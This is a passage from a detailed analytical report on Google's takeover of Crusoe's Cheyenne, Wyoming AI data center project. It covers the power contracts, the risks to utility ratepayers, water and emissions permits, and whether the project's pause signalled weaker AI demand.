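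Several companies joined the case. Microsoft said the outcome could affect its own transmission costs. Google told the commission on 5 August that it was "considering development" in Cheyenne and would become a large customer if it went ahead, although it had already filed a site plan for the campus. Two industrial customers, the explosives maker Dyno Nobel and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, hired consultants. Both had also been involved in the 2016 dispute over the original tariff. The state's consumer advocate was reviewing the proposal.

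None of them had stated a position when measuredai described the case in August, before the utility's requested deadline for a ruling. Microsoft and Google would presumably want to avoid paying for each other's lines, and the industrial companies would want to avoid paying for either's.

A similar rule already applies to wholesale customers, such as other utilities that use Black Hills' lines. Since 2025, the utility's federal transmission rates have excluded the cost of equipment it builds for a single large customer in Cheyenne. Black Hills excluded $78.8 million of equipment in the first year.

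### What a share of the network means

Even with the new charge, other customers could pay more for the shared network if Google left. Suppose the network costs $10 million a year to run, and the utility splits the cost in proportion to peak load. Suppose also that Google's campus draws 590 MW from the grid at peak, the maximum under its October agreement, and everyone else draws 439 MW, the utility's record peak. Google would pay $5.7 million a year and the others $4.3 million. If Google left, the others would have to pay the full $10 million.

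That increase isn't necessarily a loss. If the network would have cost $10 million anyway, the other customers are back to paying what they paid before Google arrived. They lose only if the utility expanded the shared network because of Google and the exit fee doesn't cover the expansion. It can be hard to tell which improvements were for Google, especially when the utility argues that improvements made for data centers benefit everyone.

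### AEP's fuel cells

AEP negotiated a way out before it committed most of the money. In January 2026 it bought fuel cells for about $2.65 billion, and the next month it told investors that the planned plant near Cheyenne had a 20-year offtake arrangement, which would take full effect only if the project met certain requirements.

AEP could pass the fuel cells back to the customer if the deal failed. Its chief financial officer put the price at AEP's cost plus roughly 10%, according to measuredai. On $2.65 billion, that comes to:

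$2.65 billion × 1.10 = $2.92 billion

AEP would therefore have made about $265 million, before other expenses, if the project had collapsed. Google could also install the fuel cells elsewhere in the United States, which is much more practical than moving a large gas turbine that is already in place.

The right to return the cells bears on how easily Google could have left the Cheyenne project in the spring of 2026. Google had no lease with Crusoe and no final contract with Black Hills, and it could ask for its advances back. But if it was already AEP's customer, as seems likely, leaving would have meant paying for or moving nearly $3 billion of fuel cells. Google was therefore probably more committed to the site's power supply than to Crusoe's buildings.

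AEP's protection may not cover all its spending. The whole plant will cost about $4 billion, $1.35 billion more than the original purchase. Some of that extra money will probably go to foundations, pipes, wiring and labor, which AEP could not easily return. If the 10% premium applies only to the cells, it would cover less than a fifth of the extra spending.

In June 2026, AEP and the customer agreed to extend the deadline for meeting the contract's conditions but kept a decision point in December. AEP announced the $4 billion plant in mid-October, so it seems to have made the main decision about two months early. *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* (Mishra, 2026) reports that a 20-year power purchase agreement with Google supports the plant.

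It is less clear whether the December decision point still has any formal role, or whether AEP kept its right to return the fuel cells. Companies often drop this kind of protection once a conditional contract becomes firm. If AEP did, it would depend on what the 20-year agreement requires Google to pay for ending it early.

Williams reports that in October AEP also had yet to finish the engineering and secure financing, although it planned to start construction before the end of the year. AEP owns 92% of the project company and funds advised by Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the other 8%, so AEP would bear most of any loss.

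AEP's shareholders would bear the loss, and its ordinary electricity customers should be protected. The company is building the plant through a subsidiary outside its regulated utility business, so it can't simply add a loss in Wyoming to household bills in the states where it is the local utility.

### Tallgrass's power plant

Tallgrass has the largest investment in the power supply, with more than $7 billion planned. Its plant would also be the hardest to use without a data center next door. Only 600 MW can flow from the power site to the wider grid, and AEP's fuel cells could use all of that capacity. Even if Tallgrass had the whole connection, it could not send most of its planned generation to the grid.

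Tallgrass couldn't sell much of the power locally, because all of the utility's existing customers together use less than 600 MW at their peak and already have a supply. It could pay for more transmission to sell the power farther away, but that would take years. It would more likely look for another data center company, using the land and gas pipeline it already owns. Google's buildings would complicate this, because a new customer would have to buy them from Google or build its own.

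Tallgrass sells its electricity to Black Hills, not to Google, so who loses money if Google stops taking power would depend mainly on whether Black Hills still had to pay Tallgrass. Companies that finance power plants usually want the buyer to make fixed payments for having the plant available, whether or not it uses the electricity. Under such a contract, Black Hills would owe Tallgrass large payments without a customer to cover them.

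The sums could be much larger than the advances. Supplying the campus at full load would cost nearly $1.6 billion a year at $100 per megawatt-hour, which is below Kearl's estimate for this kind of plant. Some of that is fuel, which nobody would buy if the generators stopped, but the fixed costs could be several hundred million dollars a year.

Black Hills can match its contracts with Google and Tallgrass so that, in every situation, Google owes Black Hills at least as much as Black Hills owes Tallgrass. A utility of its size would take a serious risk by not insisting on this. AEP's direct contract with Google also helps, because it gives Google a separate obligation for the fuel cells' output.

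### The October agreements

According to Enerdata, the agreements of early October 2026 run through 2048 and cover about 2.7 GW of supply, with demand rising until 2030. Of this supply, Williams reports that Black Hills will provide up to 590 MW from the grid and manage about 2.1 GW of contracted resources through a private microgrid, a local network serving the campus. The contracted resources are mainly the output of Tallgrass's turbines and AEP's fuel cells.

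Pattanaik reports that Black Hills will invest $1.8 billion in its own gas-fired generation. That is equal to 38% of the company's $4.7 billion five-year capital plan, which didn't include the project.

A regulated utility makes most of its profit on what it invests, so Black Hills has a good reason to make this investment. If shareholders put up half of the $1.8 billion and regulators allow a 10% return on their share, they would earn about $90 million in the first full year. The utility earns much less, and risks much less, when it buys power for Microsoft and Meta in return for a management fee.

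The agreements leave Black Hills much better off than it was in the summer, when it had a large sum it might have to refund. It now has a customer committed for more than 20 years. Google can also clearly afford the deal. Its parent, Alphabet, expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, and the new gas generation would cost about 1% of that.

Google also has more reason to stay because it owns the campus. A company that rents a data center can leave when the lease ends, but Google would have to abandon or sell buildings designed for its own computers. Telecompaper reports that Google has also promised to pay for all the energy it uses in Wyoming. That promise doesn't necessarily cover the cost of a power plant left idle after Google leaves, so who pays for the plant would depend on the contracts.

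### Are other customers protected?

Black Hills tells investors that its service to large customers supports itself and doesn't shift costs to anyone else. The October agreements make this claim much more believable, but the end date and the size of the portfolio don't prove it. The protection against shifted costs depends on how much Google must pay if it leaves early, whether its parent company guarantees the payment, and how quickly Black Hills recovers the cost of its new plant.

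A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, but Google's agreements end in 2048. The table below shows how much of the $1.8 billion would still be unpaid at different dates if the plant opened at the start of 2029 and Google repaid the cost in equal yearly amounts. The opening date is only for illustration.

| Google leaves at the end of | Unpaid cost, 20-year recovery | Unpaid cost, 30-year recovery |
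|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $1.35 billion | $1.50 billion |
| 2038 | $0.90 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 2048 | None | $0.60 billion |

With a 20-year schedule, Google would finish paying for the plant when its agreements end. A 30-year schedule would lower its yearly payments but leave $600 million of the plant's cost unpaid in 2048, even if Google met all its obligations. The plant might be worth that much to another customer by then, or there might be no demand for a gas plant that old.

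If Google left after five years and paid nothing more, the $1.35 billion remaining under the shorter schedule would come to about $33,000 for each of the 41,000 customers. Regulators would be very unlikely to add that much to household bills, so Black Hills' shareholders would be more likely than customers to bear the loss, regardless of the tariff's terms.

Ordinary customers could still lose money indirectly. A large loss would make borrowing more expensive for Black Hills, and utilities normally recover borrowing costs through their rates. Black Hills Corp. has 1.37 million gas and electricity customers in eight states, so the effect on each would probably be small, but it could reach people far from Cheyenne.

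Another data center company could also take over the power. Microsoft has agreed to buy 3,200 acres in Cheyenne for future expansion, and Howland reports that the utility signed new data center deals with Microsoft in November. If Google left for reasons of its own, Black Hills would have a good chance of finding a replacement. The chance would be much lower if Google left because the whole industry had built too much, since Microsoft would probably be cutting back too.

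## What did Google take over, and what did it change?

Google took over Crusoe's part of the Cheyenne project, the data center buildings. It cut the planned floor area by almost a quarter and halved the peak construction workforce. The power plant stayed with Tallgrass, so the change of developer had little effect on the project's emissions.

### From Crusoe to Jupiter Star Holdings

Google first disclosed its role in the campus in the site plan it filed with Laramie County on 30 June 2026. It wrote that it would be "the developer and owner of the project" through Jupiter Star Holdings, a wholly owned subsidiary, according to measuredai. In a memorandum to residents on 8 July, the county commissioners confirmed Crusoe's withdrawal, gave the campus its new name, Project Tembo, and compared Google's plan with the old one.

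Google still had to take its smaller plan through the county's process. *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne* (McCollum, 2026) includes a photograph of a county sign giving notice of Project Tembo as a proposed development. That was in mid-September, more than two months after the filing.

Google announced the data center to the wider public on 5 November, and Crusoe announced the sale of its site the next day. Crusoe was not among the four partners Google named. The least familiar of the four was the developer Related Digital, whose role is unclear. It has experience in the area. *Google призналась, что стоит за проектом гигаваттного ИИ ЦОД в Вайоминге* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the company started building a $1.2 billion data center for the neocloud CoreWeave in October 2025.

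### What did Crusoe sell in November?

Crusoe announced that Google had acquired "its site in southeast Wyoming", but Crusoe probably had no land to sell. Tallgrass's subsidiary had owned the whole industrial park, including the data center lots, since December 2025.

Crusoe had the local approvals through a subsidiary. It must also have had some right to build on Tallgrass's land, most likely a lease or an option to buy. In its announcement, Crusoe described its work in Wyoming as choosing the site, getting government approvals and planning the power supply, and did not mention any buildings or equipment. Google therefore most likely bought approvals, land rights and engineering work, though Tallgrass could also have sold the data center lots themselves to Crusoe or Google after August.

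The approvals Google paid for were useful even though it was asking the county to approve a different plan. The zoning stays with the land, and revising an approved site plan is easier than starting again. Buying Crusoe out also removed the only other company with a claim to build there.

Neither company gave a price, and *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (Авдеев, 2026) also reports it as undisclosed. Google's parent, Alphabet, has to disclose only purchases large enough to matter to its investors. This one is almost certainly too small, since Alphabet spent $51.36 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The figure is more likely to come from Crusoe, if it goes ahead with its expected stock market listing and has to publish detailed accounts.

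### Four buildings instead of five

measuredai gives these figures from the county's memorandum:

| | Crusoe's plan | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | 5 | 4 |
| Total floor area | 4.0 million sq ft | 3.08 million sq ft |
| Peak construction workforce | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The four data center buildings in Google's plan total 2.84 million square feet, or about 710,000 each. Offices, logistics and network buildings make up the other 240,000 square feet. The workforce figures cover only the data center, and Tallgrass counts its own workers separately.

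The campus's electrical load did not shrink with the buildings. In August, Black Hills was still describing a 1.8 GW data center. If that is right, Google plans to use about 584 watts per square foot, compared with 450 in Crusoe's plan:

1.8 billion watts ÷ 3.08 million sq ft = 584 watts per sq ft

An increase of 30% is plausible, because each new generation of AI chips draws more power per rack. Google also designs data centers for its own computers, while Crusoe had to design a building before it had a signed tenant. Alternatively, four buildings may not need the full 1.8 GW, and Google may be keeping some of the power for a later expansion.

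The workforce fell by much more than the floor area, probably because Google's schedule is slower. Crusoe wanted the site operating by the end of 2027, whereas Google's construction will run until 2031. Spreading the work over more years requires fewer workers at once.

Baxtel's *Google*, a directory page on the company's data centers, cites press reports that large-scale grading could start in late 2026 and that the buildings will start going up in 2027. It lists the first building for 2028. Electricity service is due in early 2028, about a year after the buildings start going up. This is fast, but Crusoe took only about 15 months at Abilene to go from the start of construction to working computers.

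### What does the $17 billion pay for?

*Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce*, Google's announcement (Walter, 2026), describes the data center as a $17 billion investment in the state. That is less than half of the $40 billion or more that Crusoe's version was supposed to cost.

Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026) reports that Google itself will invest the $17 billion. But Telecompaper attributes that figure to the project with its four partners, which could mean that it includes the power supply.

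The second reading doesn't work if the figure covers everything the partners have planned. Tallgrass says it is investing more than $7 billion, AEP's fuel cells will cost about $4 billion, and Black Hills is spending $1.8 billion. Together these come to $12.8 billion, which would leave $4.2 billion for the data center, or $2.3 million per megawatt. Even the cheapest data center buildings cost around $8 million per megawatt.

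If the whole $17 billion is for Google's campus, it comes to:

$17 billion ÷ 1,800 MW = $9.4 million per MW

This is a normal price for the buildings with their electrical and cooling equipment, but without the computers. Crusoe's figure works out at more than $22 million per megawatt, which is too much for buildings alone, so it probably included at least some of the computers. Google's lower total probably leaves out the computers, which are the most expensive part, and doesn't mean that Google has cut the project by more than half.

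Google has not committed to a timetable for the spending. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*, an article on a financial news site, calls the spending a long-term investment and notes that Google gave neither the size of the campus nor a completion date. Those details come from the county filings. $17 billion is about one month of Alphabet's capital spending at its third-quarter rate.

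### Jobs, housing and taxes

Google says the project will create thousands of jobs, but nearly all of them will be temporary. Tallgrass officials told Jean in June that they expected more than 100 permanent jobs once the data center was in service. Google may employ more people than that, but a data center needs few staff for its size.

If work on the data center and the power plant peaked at the same time, the two sites would have about 5,240 workers. That is a large workforce for a county of about 100,000 people, but Crusoe's plan could have brought 7,740, so residents will probably notice this change most.

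According to Jean, the developers planned to house these workers in rentals, hotels and RV parks instead of building a man camp, a temporary settlement for construction workers. That puts thousands of well-paid people in competition with residents for the same apartments. The developers also promised $2.9 million to help the city of Cheyenne build affordable housing, enough for about ten homes at $300,000 each.

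Other projects will add to the demand. In May the county's planners recommended approving a man camp for 5,600 people (Cowboy State Daily, *Two More Data Centers Possible*, 2026). The article does not connect the camp to Google's campus. But if the county approves it, there may be enough beds for workers from several sites, regardless of what each developer has said about its own site.

Tax revenue was one of the main attractions for the county. The commissioners were betting on jobs, taxes and long-term growth when they approved the campus in January, according to Gizmodo's *Wyoming Just Greenlit America’s Largest Data Center Project*. In November, Google pledged millions of dollars in local taxes and grants for science and technology education (Udinmwen, 2026, *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*).

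"Millions" is not very informative for a project of this size, because even a 0.1% yearly tax on $17 billion would raise $17 million. *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’* (Merzbach, 2026) found similar dissatisfaction with the other benefits and reported that Google was still working out how to invest in local schools and workers. The taxes are likely to matter more than the grants because Google must pay them every year.

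Residents may also lose the use of some public land. Bleizeffer reports that Google and Tallgrass want to lease 1,700 acres of state land, an area larger than the industrial park, and that the lease would close the land to the public.

### How much water will the campus use?

Crusoe and Google have both said that the data center will use very little water. In January, Crusoe estimated that each data center would use less water a year than three households, once its cooling system was full. Google wrote in its June plan that there would be "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after the first fill. In November, it described the data center as air-cooled.

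The two designs may not differ much. In a closed-loop system, the liquid that cools the chips can release its heat through outdoor radiators as fans blow air over them. A company can call this closed-loop cooling or air cooling, depending on which part it emphasizes. Many older data centers evaporate water for cooling, which uses less electricity but needs a constant supply of water.

The state permits allow far more water than the companies say they need. measuredai counted seven groundwater filings for the campus, with a combined ceiling of roughly 620 to 645 million gallons a year. A typical American household uses around 110,000 gallons a year, so the figures compare like this:

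| | Gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Four buildings, at three households each | 1.3 million |
| The one permanent well with cooling as a permitted use | 315 million |
| All seven filings | 620 to 645 million |

The combined ceiling is nearly 500 times what the companies' household comparison implies.

This doesn't show that the companies are lying, because a permit sets the most they may pump and not what they will pump. Almost half of the total belongs to a construction well, and the right to use it expires at the end of 2030. Builders need water for concrete and to keep dust down. The household comparison also covers only the data center, while a gas plant that makes steam needs water too. (The fuel cells use none in normal operation.)

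Tallgrass probably plans to cool its main plant mostly with air, unless it has another source of water, because the ceiling seems too low to cool it mostly by evaporation. Gas plants with ordinary cooling towers evaporate about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 1.16 GW plant running all year would evaporate about 2 billion gallons, three times the total allowed under all seven filings.

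Even so, a permanent right to 315 million gallons a year is a lot for a campus that is supposed to need almost none. Developers often ask for more than they expect to use because getting a bigger permit later is hard. If Google and Tallgrass are confident in their estimates, they could ask the state to lower the limit, which would reassure residents more than another comparison with household water use.

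Before the January vote, the Hyndman Homesites Homeowners Association, which represents a community next to the site, wrote to the commissioners with concerns about deep drilling into the aquifer, as well as traffic and noise, according to Inside Climate News. The companies responded to such concerns by saying they would take water from far below the layers that supply homes and build new roads into the site to reduce traffic on existing ones.

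The permanent well's permit gives the neighbors some protection. It allows the well to draw from either the Lance or the Fox Hills formation, two deep layers of rock, but not both, which should keep the well from connecting them. Heavy pumping might still affect other deep wells.

At the September open house, Google also promised to replenish the local watershed, McCollum reports. This would cost little if the campus uses as little water as Google says. But it may not help much with the neighbors' worry, because water returned to streams can take a very long time to reach a deep aquifer, if it gets there at all.

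The first yearly reports of water use from the production wells, due on 15 February 2027, will replace some of the guesswork with measurements, but they will cover a period of construction. Residents won't have a full year's figures from a working data center until at least 2029.

### Emissions and carbon storage

Tallgrass holds an air permit that allows the power plant to emit up to 10.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about as much as two million cars. Carbon dioxide equivalent counts other greenhouse gases according to how much they warm the climate. Google's smaller buildings did not change the limit.

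Actual emissions should be lower, because regulators calculate this limit as if the plant ran as hard as its permit allows. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and fuel cells emit about the same. If these supplied the campus at full load all year, they would emit:

15.8 million MWh × 0.4 tons = 6.3 million tons

The small turbines are less efficient, so emissions would rise if Tallgrass ran them often.

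Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* that Google promised to capture carbon dioxide emissions. But the promise does not yet cover the whole power supply. Ehsan explains that Tallgrass's storage hub will take most of the emissions from AEP's fuel cells, while capture on Tallgrass's gas turbines is still only at the engineering study stage.

It makes sense to start carbon capture with the fuel cells. A gas turbine mixes its fuel with a lot of air, so its exhaust is mostly nitrogen and the carbon dioxide is hard to separate. A fuel cell keeps the fuel and air apart, so the carbon dioxide comes out much more concentrated.

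At full output, the 702 MW of fuel cells would emit about 2.5 million tons a year. Even if AEP captured all of it, the turbines in the example above would emit about 3.8 million tons. Still, this plan is firmer than the one Crusoe and Tallgrass announced in 2025.

Other pollutants will affect people near the site more directly. Tallgrass's modeling put fine particles at 96% of the yearly federal limit and nitrogen dioxide at 99.7% of the one-hour limit, counting other sources in the area. Both can harm the lungs. The plant passes, but nitrogen dioxide is so close to the limit that a modest error in the model could mean the real level is above it. The permit requires Tallgrass to set up air monitors within 180 days of starting the plant and run them for at least three years, which should reveal such an error, though only after the plant is running.

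### Did local opposition cause the pause?

Some commentators have blamed local opposition for Crusoe's pause in June. Residents of Cheyenne were indeed signing petitions against data centers by May, and one councilman told Cowboy State Daily that development had "completely outstripped the ability of the county and the city to plan". In a July column for WyoFile, *Data centers may be far from the savior*, Drake (2026) called on local and state governments to address public concerns about water and electricity.

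But the opponents never persuaded the county to stop the project. The commissioners approved the rezoning without conditions and unanimously approved the site plans in January. Their chairman, Gunnar Malm, had openly helped promote the campus months before it came to a vote. In August 2025 he discussed it with the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, one of Wyoming's senators and the two developers, according to a press release from Laramie County (2025).

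None of the companies blamed opposition either. Crusoe told Bass that it had paused at its customer's request, and Bloomberg's sources said Google was concerned about cost and timing. A developer losing a customer would normally prefer to blame local opposition, because that is less embarrassing than the reasons reported in the press.

The timing is also wrong, because Crusoe had probably lost its place in the project by April or early May, and the reports of growing opposition date from mid-May. Even if Google worried that future protests would delay the project, replacing Crusoe would not have reduced that risk, because Google was going to build on the same land, next to the same gas plant.

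The claim may have spread because opposition has stopped or delayed many data centers elsewhere. Reuters reports that voters decided 41 local and state measures related to data centers in the November 2026 elections, and that all but one went against the industry. Google announced its $17 billion investment in Wyoming two days later.

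## Was the pause a sign of weaker demand for AI computing?

The pause probably wasn't a sign of weaker demand. In July 2026, a month after Crusoe announced it, the customer agreed to advance more money for the Cheyenne power supply, and Google has since signed power contracts through 2048. But on 10 June investors didn't know who the customer was, and some took the pause as a warning about AI spending in general. The finances of the companies that buy and rent out computing are a better reason to worry that the industry is building too much.

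### Why did Bloom Energy's shares fall?

Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells for the campus, fell especially sharply on the news. They closed at $235.92 on Wednesday 10 June, down $23.69, or about 9%, according to 龙's article *如出一辙！又一则“数据中心停工”消息引爆美国AI股新一轮调整？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

On Thursday they closed at $248.88. 杨, in *报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, published on the same site, puts the rise at over 6%, but the two closing prices give a smaller figure:

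($248.88 − $235.92) ÷ $235.92 = 5.5%

The higher figure may come from a price earlier in the day. Bloom had regained a little over half of its loss and was still about 4% below Tuesday's close.

One site could move Bloom's shares this much because AEP's order for it was so large. AEP had agreed to buy about $2.65 billion of fuel cells, equal to nearly three quarters of the revenue Bloom expected in all of 2026 ($3.4 billion to $3.8 billion).

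Bloom would probably have kept that sale even if the campus had failed, because AEP had a right to pass the fuel cells on to its customer. The greater risk was to later orders, because a customer with hundreds of megawatts of unused fuel cells would try to install them elsewhere before buying new ones.

Bloom also had plenty of other business. In April it announced that Oracle planned to buy up to 2.8 GW of its fuel cells, with 1.2 GW already under contract, and its latest quarterly revenue was 130% higher than a year earlier. But investors had priced in continued growth, so they had reason to react to any hint that data center customers were slowing down.

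The news that the project would continue doesn't fully explain Thursday's recovery. Black Hills had denied the pause before the market opened on Wednesday, and Bloom's shares fell that day anyway. Traders may have missed the utility's release, or doubted it because it still called the customer "potential". Bloomberg's report on Thursday that Google was working on a deal was much more reassuring. However, it could have affected the closing price only if traders saw it in time.

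Other factors besides Wyoming also affected Bloom's share price. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell on Wednesday, and on Tuesday traders had been buying Bloom shares, hoping the company would soon join the S&P 500.

### The Goldman Sachs argument

In internal comments about the pause, Rich Privorotsky, a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reportedly argued that so much of the market now depends on AI spending that even an isolated delay, or a change in one customer's priorities, can make investors reconsider how much demand they expect.

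Suppose investors expect a fast-growing company's revenue to grow by 30% a year for five years, then lower that forecast to 25% a year. The revenue they expect in the fifth year falls by about 18%, although no customer has canceled anything.

Investors' positions could make such a fall worse. Privorotsky put the recent returns on momentum stocks, those already rising, in the 90th percentile of the past five years. Gross exposure, the total size of investors' bets, was in the 99th percentile. Borrowing to invest had become more expensive as more investors did it, and many individuals were using funds that multiply the market's daily gains and losses. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices drop, even if they haven't changed their minds about AI.

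Privorotsky also cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from the Wyoming project, which was at an early stage and had an unidentified customer. If investors are this nervous, a delay can move prices a lot without revealing much about demand.

### What would weaker demand have looked like?

A customer that asks its developer to stop may want less computing, a different location, or a different developer. By November, observers could compare each explanation with what Google had done.

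| If Google wanted... | It would probably have... | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Less computing | Asked for its advances back and reduced its power order | Advanced more money and signed power contracts through 2048 |
| Computing elsewhere | Left Cheyenne and expanded at other sites | Expanded at other sites and kept Cheyenne |
| Another developer | Kept the site and its power supply but replaced Crusoe | Became the developer itself and bought Crusoe's site |

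The advances are the most useful evidence on the first explanation. Google could have asked for its money back in June, but it agreed to a higher limit in July.

AEP's fuel cells can't explain why Google went on to take on the cost of the buildings and sign contracts for about 2.7 GW of supply. Google would probably have had to pay for the fuel cells or move them if it left, which might have kept it at the site for a while even if it was reluctant. But a company that regretted its fuel cells would more likely have moved them to another site than made these further commitments.

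*Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google signed a deal in July for a project with 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 GWh of battery storage, due for completion in 2029. A solar farm might average a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so the project's average output would be closer to 0.6 GW. It will feed the regional grid and is not a substitute for a campus in Wyoming, but the deal is further evidence that Google was not cutting back.

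Alphabet's spending also suggests that demand had not weakened. The company raised its guidance for capital spending in 2026 to as much as $205 billion, and it was spending at about that annual rate in the third quarter, after the pause. Total spending is only a rough measure of demand at one site, because Alphabet could have dropped Cheyenne and still spent more overall. Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices for chips and equipment. But Alphabet probably would not have raised its budget if it had lost confidence in AI.

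The strongest argument that demand weakened is that Google's campus will grow more slowly than Crusoe's would have. If its load rises evenly from zero at the start of 2028 to 1.8 GW at the end of 2030, the campus will use half as much electricity over those three years as it would at constant full load.

Google may well have been content to wait. But the power supply would probably have missed Crusoe's late-2027 target anyway, so even a customer that wanted all 1.8 GW as soon as possible would have had to wait about as long.

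### Did other customers lose interest in Cheyenne?

Google's behavior can't rule out weaker demand from everyone else. The local utility offers a partial check, because it negotiates with several large companies.

In November 2025, Black Hills Corp. (2025) announced that its pipeline of data center projects had grown from more than 1 GW to more than 3 GW. A year later, Howland put the near-term pipeline at 3 GW, with another 2.5 GW at an earlier stage. It is unclear whether the pipeline grew over that year. If the 3 GW still includes Google's 1.8 GW, the near-term total has barely changed. If the utility removed Google's campus after the contracts were signed, other companies' projects have more than replaced it.

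The utility's new deals with Microsoft in November are better evidence because Microsoft made a commitment rather than just discussing one. As a longtime customer there, Microsoft would have been well placed to notice if the area had become less attractive.

### How many contracts does Crusoe have?

Crusoe also kept signing customers. It reported 4.9 GW of contracts on the day it announced the pause and more than 6 GW on 6 November, an increase of at least 22% in five months.

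These figures are for promised capacity, very little of which is running. In June, the five campuses Crusoe was developing for other companies had two working buildings, both at Abilene. They accounted for roughly 0.2 GW, about 4% of the total at the time. Crusoe's own cloud adds some working capacity in smaller data centers, including in Norway and Iceland.

Gigawatt figures can also measure different things in different contracts. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Microsoft will lease 700 MW at a new Abilene campus with a total capacity of 900 MW. Crusoe doesn't explain which number it counts, and the difference is 200 MW, as much as the two working buildings.

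The total also includes Crusoe's cloud, whose customers pay for the chips as well as the building, so a gigawatt of cloud contracts should bring in far more revenue and require far more spending than a gigawatt of contracts for the building alone. Crusoe doesn't publish how long its contracts last or what a customer must pay to leave early.

The pipeline is an even weaker measure of demand. It includes Crusoe's contracts, sites where it is negotiating with a tenant, and sites "in advanced development", which may not have a prospective tenant. Crusoe gave the total as more than 40 GW in both June and November. Losing Wyoming made no visible difference to that figure, possibly because Crusoe had already removed the project, had found replacements, or had enough other projects to stay above 40 GW.

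Past pipeline figures are also a weak guide to demand. Crusoe advertised more than 20 GW in July 2025, and by that October Converge Digest was reporting a "power pipeline" of more than 45 GW. The October figure may include energy supplies that had no data center attached. Real demand for Crusoe's campuses is unlikely to have more than doubled in three months and then stopped growing for a year.

Crusoe cites a McKinsey forecast that the world will need 156 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030. Crusoe's pipeline would be about a quarter of that. A single company with 0.2 GW running for its large customers in mid-2026 seems very unlikely to build close to that share.

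### Crusoe's finances and plans to go public

Crusoe still raised money after losing the Wyoming project. In March, before the pause, Axios (2026) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. In early July, *Crusoe reportedly in talks to raise $3 billion, tripling its valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, put the expected valuation at around $30 billion. Crusoe announced the funding on 17 September. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors agreed to put in $3.9 billion and that the $30.9 billion valuation includes this new money.

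Crusoe's valuation had roughly tripled since October 2025, but it was close to the bottom of the range Crusoe wanted in March. Investors may have valued the company lower because it lost the Wyoming project, or the top of that range may have been ambitious. Jean reported in June that Crusoe was working on a round of more than $10 billion, and the $3.9 billion was only an "initial closing", so Crusoe could still raise more.

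On 22 October, Crusoe and the lender Neuberger Specialty Finance announced a $700 million loan facility to pay for power equipment at Crusoe's data centers. This is a small part of the roughly $30 billion that Crusoe expected to spend through 2030. It is also limited evidence of demand. A lender can often repossess generators and sell them if a project fails, so such a loan depends less on the tenant than a loan for a data center building does.

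Crusoe reports more than $140 billion in total contracted value, according to Dina. ION Analytics' *Crusoe monitored for 2026 IPO as company evaluates options* put the company's expected 2025 revenue at $500 million. Crusoe's contracts are worth about 280 times that revenue, and its valuation is about 62 times that revenue.

The contracts will bring in money over many years. If they lasted 15 years on average, $140 billion would come to about $9.3 billion a year. Crusoe has to finish the buildings before the income starts, and it will share some of that income with partners such as Blue Owl, which helped finance Abilene. Much of the rest will go to lenders and suppliers.

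MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation* describes a recent five-year cloud agreement between Crusoe and the trading firm Jane Street, worth about $13 billion. The contract would bring in an average of about $2.6 billion a year, more than five times Crusoe's expected 2025 revenue. Jane Street makes its money by trading, so its payments don't depend on selling AI.

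Crusoe has been considering a stock market listing since at least late 2025, but by September 2026 it had not set a date, size or valuation. Axios (2026) reported in August that Crusoe was meeting Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, but had not begun the formal contest to choose banks. If Crusoe does list, investors will probably learn much more about its largest customers and how firm their contracts are.

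### Why other projects were stopped or delayed

Customers and developers have stopped or delayed other projects for different reasons. OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene in early 2026 is the closest to a real demand problem. The company's changing forecasts were reportedly part of the reason, but Microsoft soon took the site.

In October 2026, the developer Prometheus canceled a data center it had proposed near Casper, also in Wyoming. *Prometheus cancels data center proposal near Casper* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that the company was still pursuing another project in Uinta County, where it had already obtained several county approvals. A developer with two sites would naturally keep the one that is further along, whether because it has only one likely tenant, has limited money, or expects trouble getting approval for the other site. The cancellation alone is therefore weak evidence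 about demand.

An earlier delay at a data center in Denton, Texas, alarmed investors even though it had nothing to do with demand. CoreWeave, a neocloud, planned to rent about 260 MW of computing there to OpenAI. 龙, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that rain and strong winds in the summer of 2025 kept contractors from pouring concrete, which cost them about 60 days. Design changes then caused further delay.

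CoreWeave explained this badly on an earnings call in November 2025. Its chief executive said the trouble was at one data center, and its chief financial officer then corrected that to one data center supplier, which could mean several sites. The shares fell more than 16% in a day. Over six weeks the company lost $33 billion in market value, although OpenAI still wanted the computing.

The Denton delay was a supply problem. Crusoe's exit from Cheyenne was partly one too, if Google really was worried about the timetable. A developer's failure to deliver computing on time is not evidence that customers want less of it. But it can still hurt a company like CoreWeave, which has to pay interest on the debt for its chips whether or not they are earning anything.

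### Is AI construction outrunning demand?

The strongest evidence that the pause might have been a sign of weaker demand is that some of the biggest users of AI computing are losing a lot of money. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed large losses and very rapid revenue growth as it prepared for a possibly record-breaking stock market listing. Companies that spend more than they earn need investors to cover the difference. If investors provide less money, these companies may have to use less computing, even if their products are still popular.

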